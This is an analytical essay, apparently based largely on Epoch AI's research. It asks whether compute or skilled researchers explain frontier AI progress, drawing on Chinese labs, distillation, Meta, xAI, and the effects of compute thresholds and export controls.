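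According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. If it also had a tenth of Anthropic's compute, its effective research in Whitfill and Wu's production function would be between a twentieth and a tenth of Anthropic's at any elasticity of substitution, because it would have no surplus of either input to replace the other. The real gap is probably smaller, since many of Anthropic's staff do no research. DeepSeek's success would have to come from more productive researchers or from knowledge that other companies produced.

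### Spillover

Much knowledge does spread. Epoch AI's best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a program that Google's DeepMind showed at the end of 2020 could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy. Outsiders knew the general approach, including that the program used attention (the Transformer's central operation) and went from protein sequences to a structure in one system, but they did not know the detailed design, the loss function or the training methods. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2.

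On a scale that measures how well a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The team trained RoseTTAFold on 64 V100 chips for four weeks, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates this at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 used. But that figure seems to leave out the chip's fastest circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and counting them would roughly quadruple it, so RoseTTAFold may not have used less compute than AlphaFold 2. The team came from David Baker's laboratory, which had worked on protein structure for decades. A rough description of DeepMind's solution was enough for these experienced researchers to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the last ten points depended on details that DeepMind had not yet published.

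Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, in September 2024, and several developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. It has also heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags are longer. Still, rivals learned from the announcement that the method worked and was worth their compute, so they didn't have to test many alternatives.

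Epoch AI doubts that spillover can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that learns a method on the day of a release still has to train a model with it, which may take three months, while the leader keeps working. Spillover also goes both ways. Large American companies read DeepSeek's papers and can use its methods on far more chips, and researchers move to the richer companies as well as away from them.

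Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology spent 10% more on research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the number isn't directly comparable, and it is weak evidence about AI, where a single published method can halve a rival's costs. The two-way argument is stronger. Published knowledge that everyone shares can explain why all the followers are fairly good, but not why they need less compute than the leaders to reach the same score.

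### Distillation

Distillation favours the weaker developer, because only it has a stronger model to copy. The leader ran experiments to make its model answer well, and a weaker developer that trains on those answers gets part of the benefit without learning what the experiments were.

Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek's own use of distillation to see how much ability it can transfer. DeepSeek took several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and trained them on about 800,000 examples from R1. These examples contained about 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3's pre-training. The table gives the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

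| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled model with 7 billion parameters kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, but none of the distilled models did so on AIME or GPQA, even the one nearly as large as R1's active part. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation transfers particular skills well and broad knowledge poorly.

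The evidence is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but it also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap severalfold, but not tenfold.

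Chinese companies had plenty of access to American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

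Nathan Lambert guesses that each exchange had about 10,000 tokens. Using that figure, as Epoch AI does, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens. Even at $25 per million tokens, these would have cost about $3 million, or 2% of what MiniMax spent on development compute in a year. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Claude's outputs therefore probably contributed much more to MiniMax's models than to DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which may be more useful per token. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

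Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to argue for stricter export controls. Its statement gives the number of exchanges but not how much they improved anyone's model. Lambert thinks a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers still has to do reinforcement learning at large scale to get a good reasoning model.

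Evidence of what happens without distillation has started to appear. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, draws on unnamed people familiar with the companies. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. If those safeguards delayed the model by months, distillation was contributing substantially. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that much larger could easily be late for other reasons. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses its overseas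 chips entirely.

### How much of the gap they close

A follower six months behind the leader needs half the compute to reach the same score, because the compute required falls over time. If distillation cuts that by a further three to five times, the follower needs between a sixth and a tenth of the leader's compute, which is about what the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 showed. But the two savings overlap, because some of the yearly fall in required compute comes from training on stronger models' answers, so the combined saving is probably smaller. Tuning for public benchmarks may account for the rest of the difference.

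All of this gets a developer close to the leaders but not past them. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully make up the difference, though it admits that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. It thinks the lag has stayed fairly stable because the compute gap has too. American companies are now building data centres with millions of chips while export controls hold Chinese companies back, which Epoch AI says could widen the compute gap in the near term. It thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

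The lag may already be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, suggests that it could reach nine months. It cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models, though, so the index is a poor guide to the trend. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, had already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He has little commercial reason to say this about his own company's products, although it helps him argue that Chinese developers need more chips.

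## Meta and xAI: large computing resources without the leading model

Chinese developers came close to the leaders with a fraction of their chips, so large amounts of compute may not be necessary to reproduce most training know-how. Two American companies provide the closest test of whether compute is sufficient. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, both bought chips on a scale that few others could match. Meta has never had the leading language model, and xAI has had it only briefly.

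### Chips owned and chips used

Headline figures usually count the chips a company owns, which can differ greatly from the number its AI laboratory uses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. But outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between advanced AI and recommenders, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

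In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power five laboratories used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The last column is calculated from the median estimates.

| Developer | Chips used (median) | 90% interval | Share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 91% |
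| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 68% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 57% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 35% |

These figures include chips that run models for users. OpenAI has around a billion users and used about half of its 2025 compute to serve them, which left roughly 870,000 chips for research and training. xAI has far fewer users, and if it put nearly all its chips into research and training, it had up to 70% as many as OpenAI for that work.

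Meta and xAI therefore had less compute than the leaders, but the gap was much smaller than the tenfold gap Chinese companies face. In December 2025, both had more chips than the roughly 386,000 OpenAI used a year earlier. If compute were all that mattered, they should have been at most about a year behind, and they usually were. Their failure to take the lead is weak evidence on its own. The results they got from their chips are more informative.

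### Llama 4

Meta started buying chips early. In January 2024 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would have computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. If half of that went to language models, Meta had about three-quarters as many chips for them as OpenAI had in total at the time. Meta's capital spending was $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres. In October 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta was training its next models, Llama 4, on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s.

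Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, and they were poorly received. It advertised Maverick's high rank on a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, but it had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta also delayed its largest model, Behemoth, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model. *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), an AFP article published by ETV Bharat, says the Llama models had lagged behind the rest of the industry.

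Meta said Maverick was comparable to DeepSeek-V3 at reasoning and coding. Maverick scored slightly lower in independent tests, and DeepSeek had by then released R1, a reasoning model, while Meta had none. According to Meta's documentation, Maverick took 2.38 million GPU-hours to pre-train, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do that in about a day. The figure leaves out Behemoth, which Meta used to help train the smaller models, so the total computing time was higher. Even so, Meta did not use its advantage in chips to train a much larger model for release.

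Meta could have used its larger supply of computing for experiments. If enough compute could reproduce unpublished know-how, Meta should have developed a better training recipe than DeepSeek's, but its recipe was no better and arrived four months later. This is the clearest case against the compute claim, though Meta had other aims that may have reduced its models' performance. It wanted models that were cheap to run in its own apps and could handle images, and it was slow to adopt reasoning.

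Llama 3 had been one of the best open models a year earlier, so inexperience is not a good explanation for why Meta fell back. But by spring 2025, according to press reports, only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper were still at the company. Meta had the chips and still fell back, as one would expect if know-how depends on particular people and on how a company organises them.

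### Meta buys a new team

Zuckerberg evidently thought Meta lacked the right people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI reports that Zuckerberg delivered soup to some of them by hand, offered enormous pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 other jobs in its AI division.

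At $2 per GPU-hour, $14.3 billion would rent about 800,000 H100s for a year. If Meta could easily have replaced researchers with experiments, it would have had no reason to prefer the hires. But the money also bought half of a business with its own revenue, so the price doesn't show exactly how much Meta valued the people.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first step in a plan for scaling up. The model came within a few points of the best models on general tests. Meta also estimated, by training small models at several sizes, that its new pre-training recipe matched Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the compute.

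In October 2026 Meta followed with Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre designed to draw about a gigawatt of power. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt that index so that 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored 50 or less, and its gap to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from two points to at least eight. It led one of the nine tests, an office-work test called GDP.pdf. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 65, according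 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Ordinary users rate Meta's models more highly. In late November, Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena, where Maverick had done badly, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It had 1,512 points, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. A 15-point gap means that voters would choose Muse Wonder over Gemini 4 Carbon about 48% of the time. These votes measure taste more than ability, but Meta has clearly recovered.

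### People, or another year of compute

Meta's claim of a tenfold saving in compute is the best evidence that people were the missing input. A larger final run can't explain the saving, because the new recipe gets more from the same compute. Some of the saving would have come anyway, since Dario Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold a year. That accounts for a factor of four between April 2025 and April 2026 and leaves a factor of 2.5 or more from Meta catching up. Although Meta had plenty of chips before June 2025, it found these improvements only after replacing the people in charge, and did so within a year.

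This argument has two problems. First, Meta's experiment compute was growing at the same time. Meta rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Meta probably moved more of its own chips from recommenders to advanced AI. The same decision thus brought in both researchers and chips. Second, companies everywhere that were trying to catch up were learning from published work on reasoning models, and several Chinese companies improved as fast as Meta without hiring from OpenAI.

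People and organisation probably mattered more than the extra chips, because Meta's problem in 2024 was not a shortage of chips. It is unclear what the new staff contributed. They may have had better judgement, or remembered answers that their former employers had paid to find. Much of the improvement might also have come from new managers with the power to throw out the old recipe. After 16 months, very high pay and a gigawatt site, Meta still doesn't have the best model, so buying talent and computing power together did not quickly put it in the lead.

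### xAI

Musk started xAI with 11 other founders, most of them researchers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2024 the company built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus. It says it had 100,000 H100 GPUs running there after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92 days. This made Colossus one of the largest training clusters in the world less than two years after xAI began.

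Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, ranked first in the voting on Arena. Grok 4 topped the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it a month later. No other newcomer has caught up so fast, and xAI did it mainly by buying chips. That is strong evidence that a small, experienced team with a huge cluster can reproduce most of what the leading labs know.

Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. It estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly eight times its speculative figure for GPT-5, a slightly better model released a month later. If both figures are roughly right, xAI made up for a weaker recipe with more compute, which only a company with chips to spare can do. The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimated xAI to be slightly more efficient than OpenAI, but its margins of error are too wide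 to rank the two.

xAI has struggled to keep its place since then. At least half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI and later renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from August, shows the model at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Grok 4.7, did much worse in Arena's late November ranking for building web pages, where it entered in 29th place with 1,639 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,822, which implies that voters would prefer it to Grok 4.7 about three-quarters of the time.

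On 10 November, Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months but gave no test results, and Anthropic had released stronger models the day before. Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training. Musk said engineers had spent a lot of time cleaning its fine-tuning data and replacing the software for reinforcement learning and inference with new code, some of it written by engineers from SpaceX's satellite business. More chips would not have done either job, so some of the delay may come from the time people needed for this work, although rewriting software to run faster also gets more from the chips.

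### Renting out the chips

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1, the original site, and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. The SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, describes the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Google also signed a computing deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month (Morales, 2026, *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX*).

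xAI seems to have had spare capacity for a while. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that Colossus used less than half its computing capacity in 2025. If that means chips sat idle, xAI had enough compute to run twice as many experiments but lacked the people, software or ideas to do so. But the figure could instead be a share of the chips' peak speed, which is normally 15% to 35% for a training job, and it is unclear from the report which is meant.

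Technical problems explain some of it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had signal delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and that the chips differed between sites. Both problems make it hard to train one model across several sites, but they matter much less for serving users, because a company can split that work among many small groups of chips. When it announced the deal, Anthropic said it would use the capacity for its subscribers.

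SpaceX also got a good price. Tesla Mag reports 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed. Some of the rented chips are newer and faster, but Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. At that price, a sensible company might rent out chips that it could have used productively itself.

Still, the choice to rent out compute shows something about what SpaceX expected from its own experiments. If more experiments could reliably close the gap with Anthropic, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep the chips, as Anthropic does when it gives up sales to keep compute for research. In August 2026, Musk told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. He also temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", but he was presumably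 trying to shock his engineers, so the name is better evidence of his mood than of his strategy. In November, the president of the AI division told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic.

SpaceX's AI division now earns billions of dollars a quarter by renting out computing capacity. The division's total revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 52% of the company's total. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* says that one customer, identified by Bloomberg as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of the company's revenue. That is about $5 billion in three months, well above the original contract, and payments could reach $3.1 billion a month from December. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts rent at more than half of the company's revenue. This is probably too high, since the division's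 52% also includes revenue from the coding assistant Cursor and Grok subscriptions.

SpaceX is still developing its own models. Its AI division invested $16.44 billion in the same quarter, more than twice its revenue, and Epoch AI reported in May that SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. After early 2027, Anthropic can end its agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX may again have a great deal of spare compute. What it does with that compute would be a better test than anything so far of whether compute can reproduce unpublished training know-how.

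### What new staff bring

Both companies treated hiring as a way to obtain know-how. Researchers who change employers bring general skill and memories of specific results, and their knowledge of unpublished failures may be the more valuable part. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run is $390 million. At that price, testing a technique at a tenth of the scale would cost $39 million, which a company can save by hiring someone who remembers that the technique failed at scale.

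Researchers who leave a company can take know-how with them, and they don't always go where the most chips are. Mistral AI, a French developer, was founded in 2023 by two researchers from Meta's Llama team and one from DeepMind. Five months later it released its first model, which had 7 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the tests Mistral reported. Mistral had far fewer chips than Meta, but chips matter least for small models like these.

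Researchers also move to richer companies, as they did to Meta. In its April 2026 essay on companies with less compute, Epoch AI noted that the results of Meta's hiring spree were still to come. Muse Spark appeared the next day.

### Trade secrets in court

Companies have tried to stop know-how from leaving with their staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get trade secrets. xAI named, among others, two engineers accused of taking source code or documents and a finance executive who knew how xAI built its data centres so quickly.

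The judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used what they took.

Prosecutors had more success against a former Google engineer, whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. This case also depended on documents. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while setting up his own company in China.

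The lawsuits show that some training know-how fits in a file and that companies think it is worth suing over. They do not show that documents matter most, because the lawsuits would concern documents even if most of the value lay in people's heads. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, and courts do not treat a person's general skill and experience as the employer's property, so a company can sue over a copied file but not over good judgement.

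### No clean test

The companies with the most chips are even harder to interpret, and none of them is an example of a company that tried to take the lead and failed. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses a little under half of the company's total. Google now has some of the best models, though Lambert says it was slow to get there despite having plenty of chips. Microsoft and Amazon also own many chips and do not have leading models. But they rent many of those chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much they keep for their own models. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted what it could train until 2025.

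A developer without the leading model may also have been aiming at something else. Meta gave its Llama models away, and a company that earns its money from advertising may reasonably prefer a cheap model that is good enough for its apps. SpaceX can earn more from renting out chips than from Grok.

The largest obstacle to using Meta and xAI as evidence is that neither company ever lacked experienced people. Meta had run an AI laboratory since 2013, and xAI's founders came from the laboratories it wanted to catch up with. Their histories can show whether a better team gets more from the same chips, but not what a team of beginners could do with them. No company has combined a leader's compute with a staff that had never trained a large model, and investors would be unlikely to fund a company that tried.

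The closest case may be the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, which released Falcon 180B in 2023. Training the model took about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly four times as many as Meta had used for Llama 2 70B, but Falcon scored only slightly higher. The institute had some experience from smaller Falcon models, and it used far less compute than OpenAI had for GPT-4. Falcon's modest result fits the skill claim, but it does not show how well such a team would do with a leader's chips and several years of practice.

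## What limits on compute and secrecy can each hold back

Governments limit rivals' access to chips and companies keep their training recipes secret, but no one has settled how far compute can replace skill. How much either policy delays a rival depends on what that rival lacks.

### A simple model of delay

The following formula is only an illustration and comes from no published study. It gives the time a rival needs to reproduce a leader's recipe:

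delay = s × C ÷ B + H

C is what the leader spent to find the recipe. s is the share of C that the rival must spend again because it cannot learn those results any other way. B is the rival's yearly budget for experiments, and H is the time it needs to build a capable team.

In this example, C is $4.5 billion, roughly what OpenAI spent on development compute outside its final training runs in 2024, and B is $190 million, roughly Z.ai's yearly figure. H is zero for now. A rival that must rediscover 5% of the recipe spends $225 million, which takes about 14 months. Rediscovering only 1% takes $45 million and about 3 months. The table gives the delay in months for other budgets.

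| Share to rediscover | $380 million a year | $190 million a year | $95 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 20% | 28 | 57 | 114 |

Nobody has measured s, the share of the work a rival must repeat. Chinese developers have been about four to eight months behind, and if they spent all of that time on experiments, s would be between 1.4% and 2.8%. But the estimate depends on what C includes. A rival that trains smaller models can run smaller experiments, and OpenAI's 2024 experiments would have cost about $250 million at an eighteenth of the size. With that as C, a 14-month delay means the rival had to repeat 90% of the work, compared with 5% if C is the cost of the full-size experiments.

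The formula also leaves out the final training run, which needs chips too. It treats the leader's recipe as fixed, although the leader keeps improving it. Adding H to the first term assumes that the team does nothing useful until it is complete. If people learn while the experiments run, the delay is between the longer of the two terms and their sum.

### What each claim implies

Under the compute claim, H is small, so nearly all the delay comes from experiments. Chip limits lower B and secrecy raises s, and the two effects multiply. Halving a rival's budget adds about 3 months if the rival must rediscover 1% of the recipe, but 14 months if the rival must rediscover 5%.

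This also means secrecy does little against a rival with plenty of chips. If one of Dario Amodei's "$100 million secrets" really costs that much to find, a developer with Z.ai's budget would need about six months to rediscover it, and one with OpenAI's budget about eight days. Chip limits likewise do little to protect a published recipe, because s is then close to zero whatever the rival's budget.

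Short, copyable know-how is the hardest to protect. If the recipe fits in a few files, one leak brings s close to zero and cancels C, however much the leader spent. If the know-how consists of many separate results, a leak removes only the cost of the ones it reveals. Scher points out that secrets about training methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He expects guarding them to delay a covert project at first, but not to give lasting assurance that the project hasn't caught up.

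If the skill claim is right, stolen files cannot shorten H, the time needed to build a capable team. The Livermore weapons laboratory needed two and a half years for its first success, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Suppose an AI newcomer also needs 30 months to build a team, and then 14 months for experiments. A complete leak of the recipe would cut the total from 44 months to 30. Hiring an experienced team would cut it to 14 months or less, because its members would also remember some experimental results. Meta released a much better model about ten months after it started recruiting from its rivals.

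A company that believes its know-how lies mainly in its staff's skills should worry more about rivals hiring them than about stolen documents. Limits on rivals' chips may still help the company, because people build these skills by training models, and a rival with few chips gets less practice.

### Thresholds count one model at a time

Most existing compute rules apply to the compute used to train a single model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order set the same threshold for reporting until the government revoked the order in January 2025.

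Experiments rarely come near these limits. Under the assumptions used earlier, each small model Microsoft AI trained to choose its data mixture took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the European threshold. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside its final runs would pay for about 200 runs of 10^25 FLOP at $22 million each. A developer could therefore do a great deal of research without any run reaching a threshold.

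The European and Californian rules aim to identify models that may be dangerous, not to slow research, so they can meet that aim without covering the experiments. The omission matters if a government wants thresholds to stop a developer from finding better methods. A low enough threshold would catch some of that work, because developers test promising techniques at large scale. A test using a tenth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP model takes 10^24 FLOP, the limit in a draft treaty that Scher and others wrote in 2025 to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

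Thresholds also depend on someone noticing the training run. Regulators can find a very large data centre from its power use or from satellite images, but Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could spread a large run over many small sites at a higher cost. The simulations extrapolate well beyond published experiments, so the costs are uncertain, especially for the largest models. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would not help much and recommends chip registers, limits on both the memory and speed of unregistered clusters, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers don't need to distribute their experiments in this way, since ablations are already small and separate.

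### What a cap on all experiments would need

A cap on total compute would act on B directly. Barnett suggests that a regulator could set a FLOP cap as a renewable budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, or cap the hardware a developer may own or use.

Either version needs a regulator that knows who controls which chips, including those that a developer rents from several cloud companies or through subsidiaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute, and none had an independent way to check the figures. Cloud companies already keep billing records that could help, but each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that developers own.

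A cap on experiments alone would be harder still, because the regulator would have to separate research from serving customers. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the chip owner cooperates, but Ansari found no systematic tests of how well it works when the owner tries to disguise the work. Some research also looks exactly like ordinary service, because a model writing synthetic data or attempting reinforcement learning problems does the same kind of calculation as one answering a customer. Capping all compute would avoid this problem but would also limit how many customers a company could serve.

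The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began now, a metered cap could take effect between about 2032 and 2034.

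### The case for export controls

Export controls try to lower a rival country's B without measuring anybody's experiments. Dario Amodei made the case for them at the Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a cheap and capable model. His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year.
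2. At any moment, though, a developer that spends more on chips gets a better model.
3. A cheap Chinese model therefore doesn't show that the controls failed. As methods improve, a billion dollars buys a more capable model, so it matters more who can spend a billion dollars on chips.
4. Smugglers can move some chips, but hardly the millions that American companies are starting to install.

Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. But his argument is mainly about the size of the final training run, and it doesn't depend on either claim about know-how, because even a developer with a perfect recipe needs chips to use it.

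His own figures also suggest how long the controls can hold a rival back. If the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach that level about 20 months after the leader. Chinese developers have usually needed less than half that time, helped by spillover and distillation. The controls therefore seem to delay each level by months, and only while they stay in place.

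Barnett's count of published techniques supports the main objection. Since researchers found about half of them with little compute, he concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in training methods, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for the research. The formula's result depends heavily on what the rival has to pay for. If C is only the $3.3 million that the 36 techniques cost to discover, a rival with $190 million a year could repeat all of that work in under a week. If C is $4.5 billion and nothing leaks, the rival needs 24 years, as Z.ai did in the earlier example.

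Neither figure is realistic, because the first leaves out failures and large-scale checks, and the second is based on the assumption that the rival learns nothing from others. The two arguments are compatible, because chip limits can make it hard to check a technique at large scale and to train a large model with it while barely affecting small experiments. If new techniques keep needing more hardware, as Barnett expects, chip limits could begin to slow discovery too.

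Another, longer-term objection is that export controls give Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, a protected home market in which to improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the best argument against the controls. Amodei accepted that the controls might stimulate Chinese chipmakers. He put Huawei about four years behind and expected the gap to close within ten or twenty years, but thought the next ten years would decide who leads in AI. So the disagreement is largely about how fast Huawei can catch up, and whether a lead in the meantime is worth a stronger competitor afterwards.

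### Export controls in December 2026

American policy both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for exporting certain chips to China and Macau, so that officials judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. The administration also let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25% of the revenue.

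Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, even when they could not buy the same chips for use at home. In November the bureau partly closed this route. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count together. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies.

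The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting that many for a year costs about $13 million, or 7% of what Z.ai spent on experiments. In a year, the chips would do nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took. They also have over 90 times the capacity of the eight H100s that were enough for many of the techniques in Barnett's count. The rule can therefore hold back large checks and the newest large models, but it leaves plenty of compute for small experiments.

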